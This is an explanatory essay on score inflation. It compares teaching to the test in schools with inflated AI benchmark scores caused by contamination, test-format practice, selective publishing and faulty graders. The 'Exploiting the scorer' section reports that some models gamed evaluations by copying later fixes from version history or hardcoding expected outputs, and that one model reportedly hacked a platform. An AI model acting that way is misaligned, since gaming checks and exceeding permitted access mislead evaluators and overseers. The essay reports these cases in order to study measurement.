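In the 1980s, John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that every state using nationally standardised tests claimed to be above the national average. He blamed dishonest educators and poor security. Schools often gave these tests themselves and reused the same questions for years. *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017) points out that the tests carried no formal penalties or rewards, although officials liked to boast about the results. University admission tests and professional licensing exams matter far more to the people who take them, yet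 Phelps sees no sign of score inflation in either. Phelps credits tight security and regularly changed questions.

An earlier article, *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), tries to separate the two explanations using Cannell's data. In an analysis of 20 states, those with a high-stakes test had somewhat less inflation on their nationally standardised tests, though the difference could be chance. The analysis didn't support Phelps's own explanation either, since test security made no clear difference after accounting for other factors. Phelps concedes that the security data were poor, because some states may have described the precautions for a different test. The inflated scores also came from tests without formal stakes, so they can't show whether scores on high-stakes tests were inflated.

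Phelps objects that nobody can repeat the 1991 study without knowing the district or the tests, that it never progressed beyond preliminary findings, and that it is unclear what stakes the third-grade test had. Koretz has since said that teachers felt strong pressure but faced no tangible sanctions, and argues that the pressure is what matters. Phelps also thinks it unsurprising that pupils do worse on a test that covers different material or doesn't count.

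The difference in material is a reasonable objection to the comparison with the old test, since the curriculum may have changed in four years. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with the test that the researchers wrote to match the current curriculum. Pupils did equally well on the parallel form although it didn't count, which is a problem for the argument about effort. Phelps takes the equal scores as a reason to doubt that the official test had high stakes. That may be right, but if the official test gave pupils no extra reason to try, extra effort can't explain their higher scores on it.

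The results on the parallel form also count against the idea that pupils had simply seen the questions in advance, since they should then have done worse on different questions. However, pupils took the parallel form a few weeks after the official test, so Koretz and colleagues couldn't rule out that extra practice had offset some of the loss.

Phelps has better evidence for doubting that drilling pupils on a test's format raises scores much. A review by Becker found that coaching for the SAT raised scores by only .09 standard deviations on the verbal section and .16 on mathematics. Phelps also cites studies in which pupils did worse when teachers spent more than a little time on test preparation. These results suggest that drilling on format alone probably doesn't explain gains as large as those in Texas. They are weaker evidence about reallocation, because coaching courses are short and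 a school can change what it teaches all year.

Better security would stop educators from changing answers or leaking questions, but it would not prevent reallocation, which requires only past papers and a test that repeatedly covers the same topics.

### Do pupils benefit in later life?

Pupils may benefit from the pressure on their schools even when it inflates their scores. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. To avoid a rating of Low-Performing, a high school needed at least 25 percent of its tenth-graders to pass each exam in 1995, and the requirement rose by five percentage points a year to 50 percent in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next, so the researchers could compare successive year groups within the same school.

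Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that pupils in year groups that put their school at risk scored higher in mathematics, were more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. The benefits went to pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam, who were 1.3 percentage points more likely to earn a degree and earned about $300 more a year at 25. The pupils also took more mathematics courses, which accounted statistically for nearly all of the effect on degrees and earnings.

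Some better schools had a different incentive, because only a few low-scoring pupils kept them from earning the higher rating of Recognized. In these schools, low-scoring pupils were more than twice as likely to be newly classified as needing special education, which meant their scores no longer counted. Low-scoring pupils also took less demanding courses, and at 25, those from these year groups earned an average of $748 less a year.

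These findings are compatible with those of Klein and colleagues, because schools can teach pupils more mathematics while scores rise by more than the pupils' knowledge does. Deming and colleagues' results show that the effect depended on how a school responded. Large schools with many failing pupils could escape a bad rating only by teaching more to a lot of them, while a small school could improve its rating by reclassifying a handful. Because the study compared schools under more and less pressure within the same system, it can't show whether the system as a whole did more good than harm.

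Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, offer broader evidence that raising scores can help pupils. They linked school and tax records for more than a million children and estimated each teacher's value added, meaning how much the teacher raised pupils' scores. Pupils with high value-added teachers were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that one year with a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation higher raised earnings at age 28 by about 1 percent.

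The Fordham Institute notes that most of these data come from before No Child Left Behind, when teachers had less reason to teach to the test. Score gains may have been a good sign of useful learning partly because fewer teachers were pursuing them for their own sake. The Fordham Institute adds that the benefits of good teachers could equally be larger now, and these data can't show whether they have grown or shrunk.

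### When is teaching to the test harmless?

Teaching to the test does no harm if the test covers everything people want to know about. A class that practises all the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 before a test on all of them has learned the whole domain. Spending more time on tested topics can even be an improvement if they matter more than the topics they replace. A school that cuts music to teach more mathematics may be making a mistake, but the cut does not make its mathematics scores misleading.

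A little coaching can also make scores more accurate. Pupils who have never seen a multiple-choice question may do badly for reasons unrelated to the subject. Koretz thinks coaching can be desirable when a format is unusual enough to hold pupils back, and Phelps also supports a brief introduction to the format.

The economist Eric Hanushek suggested testing each pupil on a random selection from a large bank of questions covering all the relevant material. Schools could see the bank in advance, because the best way to prepare would be to teach the whole subject. If the bank covered 1,000 skills and each year's test drew 50 at random, a student would have to learn about 300 more skills to raise their average score from 50 to 80 percent, compared with 15 if the test covered the same 50 skills every year. The bank would have to be large and varied enough that learning the skills was easier than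 memorising the answers.

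## Have AI benchmark scores been inflated in the same way?

AI developers have reasons to pursue high benchmark scores, just as schools did under No Child Left Behind. High scores attract customers and investors, and companies also use scores to make decisions during training. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* says that AI companies use benchmarks more as training targets than to monitor progress. Companies try to raise their scores on 50 or more benchmarks, then report their results on some of the public ones.

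A score can rise faster than ability in at least four ways, each with a rough counterpart in schools.

| How the score rises | School counterpart | One way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has trained on the test's questions or answers | Pupils see the paper in advance | Ask new questions of the same kind, or search the training data |
| The model has trained on the type of task in the test | Reallocation and coaching | Give every model the same preparation |
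| The developer publishes the best of many results | A pupil sits the exam many times and submits the best paper | Test the chosen version again |
| The model exploits the scoring | Someone changes the answers | Read the record of what the model did |

### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well models fix software bugs. Each of its 500 tasks is a real bug from an open-source Python project. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests determine whether its own fix works. The projects and their fixes are public, and many AI developers train on this kind of code.

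OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or repairs. Given only one task's ID, Gemini produced the exact line numbers that the repair had changed. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much.

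The second reason is that many of the hidden checks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the checks required a function called get_annotation, a name not given in the task, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best score had already risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

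Leaked answers help a model more when the checks are faulty, because a model that remembers the original repair knows which name to use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required an option that the task didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the program had added it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of its score. The effect of contamination could be smaller than that, because some of the successes may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not estimate it.

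Developers can search a model's training data for leaked test questions, which schools cannot do with a pupil's memory. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Many searches look only for matching text, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that these can miss paraphrased questions. The search of Olmo 3's training data found the same weakness. Checking 1,535 tasks is also much easier than checking all of a model's pretraining text.

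### New questions in the old style

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can write new questions and check whether its scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school math word problems. They wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people were asked to find the one new problem in a set of five, they were right 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

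The worst-affected models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. But these models had also learned some mathematics. For example, the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

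GSM1k is a parallel form, like the one in Koretz's study, so it can detect memorised questions but not broader preparation. A model that has practised on a million similar word problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, even if it struggles with the same mathematics presented differently.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) stayed even closer to the original test, turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and changing the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Google's Gemma2-9B scored 87.0 percent on the originals and averaged 79.1 percent on the new versions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.0 and averaged 94.9. The new versions tend to contain larger numbers, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drops.

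Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant statement to each question. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.0 percent, which they took as a sign that models match patterns without really reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat of that test in 2026 with newly written statements, since the originals are not public. Scores again dropped sharply, but when another model checked the 945 added statements, it classified only 117 as clearly irrelevant. One rejected statement was that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been ruled two-pointers, which a sensible reader might take into account. On the 117 questions that passed this check, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most 2 points, which could be due to chance. If rewriting a test changes the problems, it can therefore make the original scores look inflated.

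### Practice at the type of task

A developer can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to its pretraining text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They wanted to know how much it affects comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as cheating.

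They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted this formula to separate the two effects:

score = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point below which models only guess. N is 1 for models newer than November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the lead was half a point on each test.

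To find out what the newer models were better at, the researchers asked knowledge and common-sense questions in two formats. In one, the prompt listed the options and the model picked a letter. In the other, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers took the option the model rated as the most likely continuation as its answer. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in points. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

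| Test | No list of options | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are too large to be due to chance. For a given amount of computing power, the newer models were much better at answering multiple-choice questions but apparently had no more knowledge. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the newer models led on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag only when the researchers changed the format.

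Equal preparation also changed the ranking of model families. Before this preparation, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 beat Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, none of the three families was clearly better than the others at equal computing power.

Not all of this is inflation. Pythia's low score on MMLU was misleading because the format was unfamiliar, and preparation made the score more accurate, as a brief introduction to multiple choice does for pupils. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, since 600,000 problems amount to a course in mathematics. If only one of two pupils has studied algebra, they may tie after both take a course in it, but the first pupil's earlier lead was still real. The GSM8K result does show that older models could catch up with newer ones after relatively little extra training.

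Something similar may be true of models trained to reason. Seven-billion-weight models trained for mathematical reasoning beat the original Qwen2.5-Math by 27 points on average. The gap almost disappeared when Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning before the test. This training used one question with its answer and then the test's own questions without answers, rewarding each model when its answer matched its own most common one.

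Practising on the test's questions could have inflated the scores. To check, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions from one benchmark, and the models scored almost the same on both halves. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept their lead, so their training had done more than familiarise them with the test. For the other models, the result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

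If uneven preparation distorts rankings, equal preparation should make different benchmarks agree more often. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better about 76 percent of the time before fine-tuning and about 88 percent afterwards. The rankings after fine-tuning show which model has the most potential with further training, so someone who plans to use a model as it comes still needs to know how it performs without that training.

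### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

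Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much a company could gain. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher rating would have gained several places by luck. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

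Companies normally test versions that differ, so the one they choose may really be better. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the rules.

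Companies that take part can also collect the visitors' requests and train their models on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefits for other tasks were limited. Koretz found a similar pattern in schools, where scores rose much more on the familiar test than elsewhere.

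Luck affects scores on fixed benchmarks less than scores based on votes, but it still has some effect. Lambert reports that repeated runs of the same model typically varied by about 0.25 points on a mathematics benchmark and 1.5 on a science one. Companies can also gradually tune a model to a benchmark's questions without training it on them, by testing hundreds of versions on the same questions and keeping whichever does best.

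### Exploiting the scorer

Models sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. Lambert describes an open model that, in 24 percent of its SWE-bench attempts, searched the program's version history for the later fix. Other models have written the expected outputs directly into the code. Lambert also mentions that an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

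This can happen without the developer intending it, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high grade, and copying the repair is often easier than working it out. The 24 percent doesn't mean that the model's score was 24 points too high, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the later history and failed others even with it. Testers can measure the difference by removing that history and rerunning the test. They can also read a record of every command the model ran, whereas investigators of a school cheating scandal often have little more than erased answers.

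### Do the gains hold up on new tests?

Before language models, researchers worried that years of work on the same image-recognition tests had inflated scores. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new versions of two of these tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Scores fell, but the ranking of models largely held. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt cite several other studies in which image-recognition rankings carried over to new tests. If some teams had tuned their models to the old images much more than other teams had, the ranking should have changed. A stable ranking can't rule out inflation that affected every model equally, as with the three pupils whose teacher drilled the whole class on the vocabulary test.

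Language models may be more vulnerable, because their training data is so varied that it can include practice for almost any test. Even puzzles designed to resist practice have become familiar. People wrote every ARC-AGI puzzle by hand, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that each follows a different logic. During testing for that competition, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet its reasoning used ARC's standard code for which number represents which colour. It had evidently seen such puzzles in training. It may not have seen the answers, but it may have had far more practice than the designers intended.

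In early December 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the competition, reported that the best verified scores on the second version of the puzzles were 37.6 percent for an ordinary commercial model and 54 percent for a system built around Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear how much familiarity with the format contributed to these scores.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. Familiarity with older games sometimes hurt performance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger, much as people in the water-jar experiment kept using a formula that no longer suited the problem.

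Some of the games are public and others are hidden. In August 2026, Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reported that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4, just above the human baseline of 95.4, after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Learning from a manual is a useful skill, but this score shows little about how well Gemini would do at a game with no manual. Only the hidden games can test that, and in mid-2026 ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-3 as still hard for AI.

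Models have done much better on other new problems. The best models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. The proofs of open problems are the strongest evidence of progress, because there were no existing answers to leak into the training data. Models have become far better at mathematics, even if their benchmark scores have been inflated.

### How much of the improvement is inflation?

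Schools and AI developers are under similar pressure, but developers can give their models much more practice. A school that adds an hour of test preparation has to take that hour from another lesson, while a developer can generate hundreds of thousands of problems and buy more computing power to train on them. Developers can also measure the effect of practice better, by searching their training data or by training one copy of a model with the practice and another without it. Outsiders seldom benefit from these measurements. Lambert notes that no company discloses which public benchmarks it kept out of its training decisions.

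Competition makes it hard for developers to show restraint in preparing for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models this mathematically and finds that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by preparing differently. Under mild conditions, tuning every AI model in the same way before the test removes this problem and ranks the models by their underlying quality.

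The evidence for inflation is strongest for small leads and for comparisons between differently prepared models. A lead of a few places on Chatbot Arena can be luck, and a six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is no larger than what GPT-5.2 gained by solving 31 nearly impossible tasks. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, preparation accounted for nearly all of the newer models' lead at equal computing power. Once every model had the same practice, measured progress per unit of computing power since November 2023 fell to about a sixth. That figure leaves out improvement from using more computing power, which has been a large part of progress in AI.

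These estimates come from different models, years and benchmarks, so they can't be added together. To estimate the total inflation for the leading models of late 2026, researchers would need to compare those models' gains on public benchmarks with their gains over the same period on audit tests of the same abilities. Klein and colleagues could make a similar comparison in Texas because a separate national test already existed, but none of these studies makes one for the latest models.

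## Do tests that resemble real work predict it better?

One response to score inflation is to test people on tasks that resemble the real work or situation of interest, which educators call authentic assessment. If pupils have to run an experiment in the exam, a teacher who prepares them for it also teaches them to run experiments. AI developers have also moved from quiz questions towards tasks like repairing real software.

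### The case for authentic tests

Linn, Baker and Dunbar's *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* names the psychologist Norman Frederiksen among the critics who argued in the 1980s that standardised tests put too much weight on facts and on tidy problems with no context. A multiple-choice grammar question is useful only because pupils who get it right can probably write well, whereas an essay tests their writing directly.

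*The Case for Authentic Assessment* (Wiggins, 1990) compared relying on conventional tests to judging people's driving from a written test alone. Wiggins also thought teachers could teach to an authentic test without making its results less valid, as music teachers and military trainers do. Professionals usually know in advance which report or legal case they will work on, whereas a conventional test has to stay secret.

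The comparison with music works only for some purposes. A pianist can practise a recital for months because the audience has come to hear those pieces. But if a conservatory wants to know how well she plays in general, it learns less from a rehearsed programme, for the same reason that Messick's sight-reading exercise overstates the skill of someone who has practised the piece. Schools are usually like the conservatory, because they want to know how well students do experiments in general, not just the one in the exam.

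Wiggins accepted that conventional tests are probably adequate for monitoring performance, and mainly argued that authentic tests would improve teaching. Wiggins estimated that marking authentic tests costs about $2 per pupil, compared with one cent for multiple choice.

### Why isn't resemblance enough?

Linn and colleagues saw promise in the new tests but thought their supporters too often assumed that realistic tasks were valid. They describe a geometry teacher in New York who had won recognition for pupils' results on the state exam. The exam required written proofs, which is what mathematicians produce, but only twelve proofs could come up and the pupils had memorised all of them.

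The same thing could happen with an open-ended question. In one California question, James knows that half the students from his school get into the nearby public university and half get into the local private college. He concludes that he is sure to get into one of them, and pupils have to explain why he may be wrong. A pupil who works out that the same students might get into both has reasoned well. But if similar questions appeared every year, pupils could memorise a good explanation. How much thinking a task requires depends on what the pupil has seen before, so examiners can't judge it from the task alone.

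Linn and colleagues therefore proposed eight criteria for judging any test: its effects on teaching, its fairness, whether performance carries over to other tasks in the domain, how complex the pupils' thinking is, the quality of the content, how much of the subject the tasks cover, whether pupils find them meaningful, and cost. Multiple-choice tests have to meet these criteria too, so they need evidence that pupils can use the same skills on real problems.

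Some of the criteria conflict. Longer reading passages are more like real reading, but a test has room for fewer of them, so a pupil who happens to know about one of the topics gains a bigger advantage. A realistic format also doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups. In the national tests of 1988, the gap between white and black pupils was .65 to .70 standard deviations in reading, which was mostly multiple choice, and .62 to .72 in writing, where pupils wrote essays.

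### How many tasks does it take?

When a pupil does well on one experiment, an examiner needs to know how far that result would hold with a different experiment, marker or day. Examiners can estimate this with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It splits the variation in scores into parts. Person variance comes from lasting differences between test-takers, such as some pupils being better at science across all the tasks. Person-by-task variance arises because different people do well on different tasks. For example, Anil might do better than Beth on circuits but worse on insects.

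If markers agree and tasks are the only source of error, the theory gives this coefficient for ranking people:

coefficient = person variance ÷ (person variance + person-by-task variance ÷ number of tasks)

A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would be the same whichever tasks the examiner drew, and 0 means it depends entirely on the draw. If the person-by-task variance is four times the person variance, the coefficient with one task is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or .2. With four tasks it is 1 ÷ (1 + 4/4), or .5, and it takes 16 tasks to reach 1 ÷ (1 + 4/16), or .8, a common target.

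Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied the theory to practical tests in schools and the American armed forces. Trained markers agreed so closely that one marker was probably enough. In every case, the largest source of error was that people's relative performance changed from task to task.

| Assessment | Example of a task | Coefficient with one task | Tasks needed for about .80 |
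|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Find which paper towel absorbs most | .15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | Describe a rectangle so that a friend on the telephone could draw it | .21 | 15 |
| California's science assessment | Find out why fish are dying in a lake | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | Read engine gauges | .19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | Set up a helicopter landing zone | .12 | 35 |

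The military results are especially informative because the tasks came from the job itself and retired non-commissioned officers scored them. A rifleman's score for setting up one landing zone still poorly predicted how he ranked across the rest of the job.

Which pupils did well varied considerably even across six versions of one electrical puzzle, in which they worked out what was inside a sealed box. This counts against the suggestion, made by defenders of practical tests, that the tasks had been too different from one another. Making tasks more alike would also make them less representative of the subject. Shavelson and colleagues point out that multiple-choice science tests typically have about 40 questions, so it isn't surprising that a few experiments are not enough. But an experiment takes much longer than a multiple-choice question. They estimated that a reliable test made up of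 15-minute tasks like California's would take two and a half hours.

Results also varied from one date to another. In a small part of the study, 26 pupils did the same two experiments in May and October. About 59 percent of the variation in scores came from pupils doing better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. Lasting differences between pupils accounted for only 4 percent, partly because most of these pupils had similarly high scores.

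Measuring a school's average reliably takes fewer tasks per pupil than measuring each pupil's ability, because the errors in individual pupils' scores partly cancel out. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that testing 100 pupils per school on five tasks would be enough to rank California's schools reliably. Examiners can also give different pupils different tasks, as the national assessment does.

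### Does the form of the test matter?

Shavelson and colleagues also compared four ways of giving the same two science tasks to 186 pupils. Out of six points, pupils averaged 3.35 when an expert watched them do the experiments, 3.21 when a marker read the notebooks in which they had recorded them, 3.90 on a computer simulation and 1.85 on short written questions.

The pupils' ranking also changed. Agreement between two methods averaged only .42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Notebooks were the exception. Their scores correlated with the observers' scores at .84 on the electrical task and .71 on an experiment with insects. A school could therefore collect notebooks instead of paying observers, but written questions would produce a different ranking of its pupils in science.

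This supports part of the argument for realistic tests, because the short questions evidently missed something that the experiments captured, or measured something that the experiments didn't. It doesn't establish that the experiments were better predictors. Testing that would require following the pupils and comparing their scores on each method with how well they did science later.

### Kentucky's experiment

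Kentucky's 1990 education reform introduced tests that resemble real work across the whole state. The assessment began in 1992 and consisted of essays, practical tasks and collected classwork. *Ky. Student Assessments Called 'Seriously Flawed'* (Harp, 1995) reports that it had no multiple-choice questions, and that in 1995 the state paid $26 million to teachers in schools that met their improvement targets. State officials wanted the test to lead teachers to spend more class time on writing and problem-solving.

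Education Week reported that the state's reading index rose from 32.4 to 63.8 in elementary schools between the 1992–93 and 1996–97 school years, and from 20.2 to 54 in high schools. It also reported that twelfth-graders' average across five subjects rose from 27.9 to 38.4 in a single year. Better education alone is unlikely to explain that one-year rise of more than a third, because each year's twelfth-graders were a new group who had done most of their schooling before the reform.

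In 1995 a panel of five testing experts, including Koretz, told legislators that the gains did not match pupils' performance on other standardised tests. It also found that the marking of collected classwork was too subjective and that year-to-year comparisons were unreliable. Thomas Boysen, the state's education commissioner, objected that the panel had not said how exaggerated the gains were and had ignored the effect on teaching.

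In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Even if some of that preparation only helped pupils get used to a strange format, the gains would still exaggerate how much pupils had learned, because the first scores would have been too low.

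Outside tests suggest some real progress. The state's fourth-graders averaged 211.6 in reading on the national assessment in 1994 and 217.5 in 1998, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. But Lauress Wise notes that the share of pupils excluded from the national test grew from 3.9 to 8.9 percent. If the extra 5 percent would have averaged 40 points less than the others, including them would cut the gain from about six points to about four. Scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, stayed flat throughout the 1990s, according to a critical account of the reform from the Hoover Institution.

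These scales differ too much to measure the inflation in Kentucky's scores by simple subtraction. Koretz, who had studied the state's results for years, told Education Week in 2008 that they included some of the most serious inflation in the research literature. Kentucky's legislature had replaced the test by 1998, and Education Week reported that the new one gave less weight to practical tasks and added sections from a national test.

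Wiggins's claim that teachers can safely teach to authentic tests therefore holds only if the tests are hard to predict. Teachers can prepare pupils for a predictable essay format or marking guide much as they can for predictable multiple-choice questions. Realistic tasks may even be easier to prepare for narrowly, because each test contains so few of them. Boysen's point about teaching is still reasonable, because pupils who practise essays only to score well on a test still get practice at writing.

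### How realistic are work-like tests for AI?

Several of the AI benchmarks in earlier sections take something from real work, but each leaves out other parts of it.

| Test | Taken from real work | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real programs and real bug reports | Colleagues to question, and a judgement on whether the repair is clear and easy to maintain |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems that take hours to build | Variety, since there are only 20 tasks |
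| Chatbot Arena | Requests in visitors' own words | Any check on whether the answer was correct or useful later |

SWE-bench Verified shows that realistic tasks don't guarantee realistic grading. Its hidden tests sometimes rejected a correct repair because a function didn't have the name they expected, though a programmer's colleagues would probably have accepted it. Such errors make a model look worse than it would at work. The tests could also pass a repair that a colleague would reject because the code was impossible to follow, which makes the model look better than it would at work. Since the score can be wrong in either direction, nobody can correct it by assuming that it is always too high.

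A test that ends after a single repair would also not show the cycle of returning bugs that Sutskever described.

Real material can also make contamination worse, as it did with the public bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A bug invented for the test would be less authentic but less likely to leak. A company can avoid this trade-off by testing models on recent work from its own private files.

### Matching the experts without matching the outcome

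A model can do a realistic task just as experts do and still not achieve the task's purpose. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) checked for this in education. Sixteen leading language models rated seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, using the same kinds of rating scale as trained observers. Hardy and Kim compared the models' ratings with the observers' ratings and with each teacher's value added.

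Hardy and Kim measured agreement by checking whether two sources, such as a model and the observers, put each pair of lessons in the same order. If the two agree on 60 of 100 pairs and disagree on 40, with no ties, the agreement is (60 − 40) ÷ 100, or .2. A negative number means they disagree more often than they agree. Comparing order avoids penalising a model just because it gives every lesson high marks.

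Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' did not match pupils' learning gains correspondingly better. In many cases, their ratings were more negatively related to those gains. A school that chose a model because it rated lessons like an expert could therefore favour the teachers whose pupils learned less.

The models also agreed with one another more than with the observers. Hardy and Kim tried combining several models' ratings, both by accepting only unanimous verdicts and by giving more weight to models with better scores on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. The combined ratings matched learning gains even less well, so agreement between models gives a school little reason for reassurance.

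Averaging the scores of several model judges reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with a variance of 3 and an individual part with a variance of 1. Averaging 16 judges lowers the error variance only from 4 to 3 + 1/16, or about 3.06. If the judges share a mistaken idea of good teaching, averaging keeps that mistake and removes the noise that had partly hidden it. Similarly, the close agreement between Shavelson and colleagues' markers showed that the marking was consistent, but not that it rewarded the right things.

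Hardy and Kim used generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in error came from models, instructions, lessons and aspects of teaching. The choice of model and instructions reliably accounted for only 15 percent, so switching models or rewording the instructions would probably not fix most of the problem. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share a weakness because they were trained on similar internet text, which contains very few transcripts of real lessons.

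The comparison has several weaknesses. Value added covers a teacher's whole year, while the models had only a transcript of part of a lesson. The observers watched video, which shows more than a transcript. Value added is also only an estimate of what a teacher contributes. The observers' ratings may predict learning poorly too, and then so would a model that copied them perfectly. Developers often use expert judgement as the final standard for realistic tasks, so that possibility is a reason to check outcomes directly.

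### A few long tasks or many short ones?

Evaluators have to weigh realism against the number of tasks. Suppose a team can write and mark either 96 short tasks or three long ones that closely resemble the job. If, for both kinds of task, the variance from models doing well on different tasks is four times the variance from consistent differences between models, the coefficient is .96 for the 96 short tasks and .43 for the three long ones.

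The square root of the coefficient is roughly the correlation between a model's score and how well it would do across all tasks of that kind. This correlation is .98 for the short test and .65 for the long one. If ability on short tasks correlates at *r* with ability on long ones, the short test's correlation with ability on long tasks is .98 × *r*. The short test, though less realistic, therefore predicts the job better than the long test whenever *r* is above about .67.

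*r* could easily be that high across models of all kinds, judging by the correlations between AI tasks that Kearns describes. But range restriction would lower it among a few leading models. For a buyer, choosing among those models is more like ranking Shavelson and colleagues' 26 similar pupils, where the ranking can depend on which tasks are in the test.

With Kearns's average correlation of .64, the same formula implies that about three tasks would be enough for a coefficient of .8 across a wide range of models, if each task has many questions, as Kearns's did. If the variance in overall ability is only a tenth as large among the leading models, and their differences from task to task stay the same, the number rises to about 23. The buyer would then need many different tasks from the job to pick the best model reliably, even if every task were perfectly realistic.

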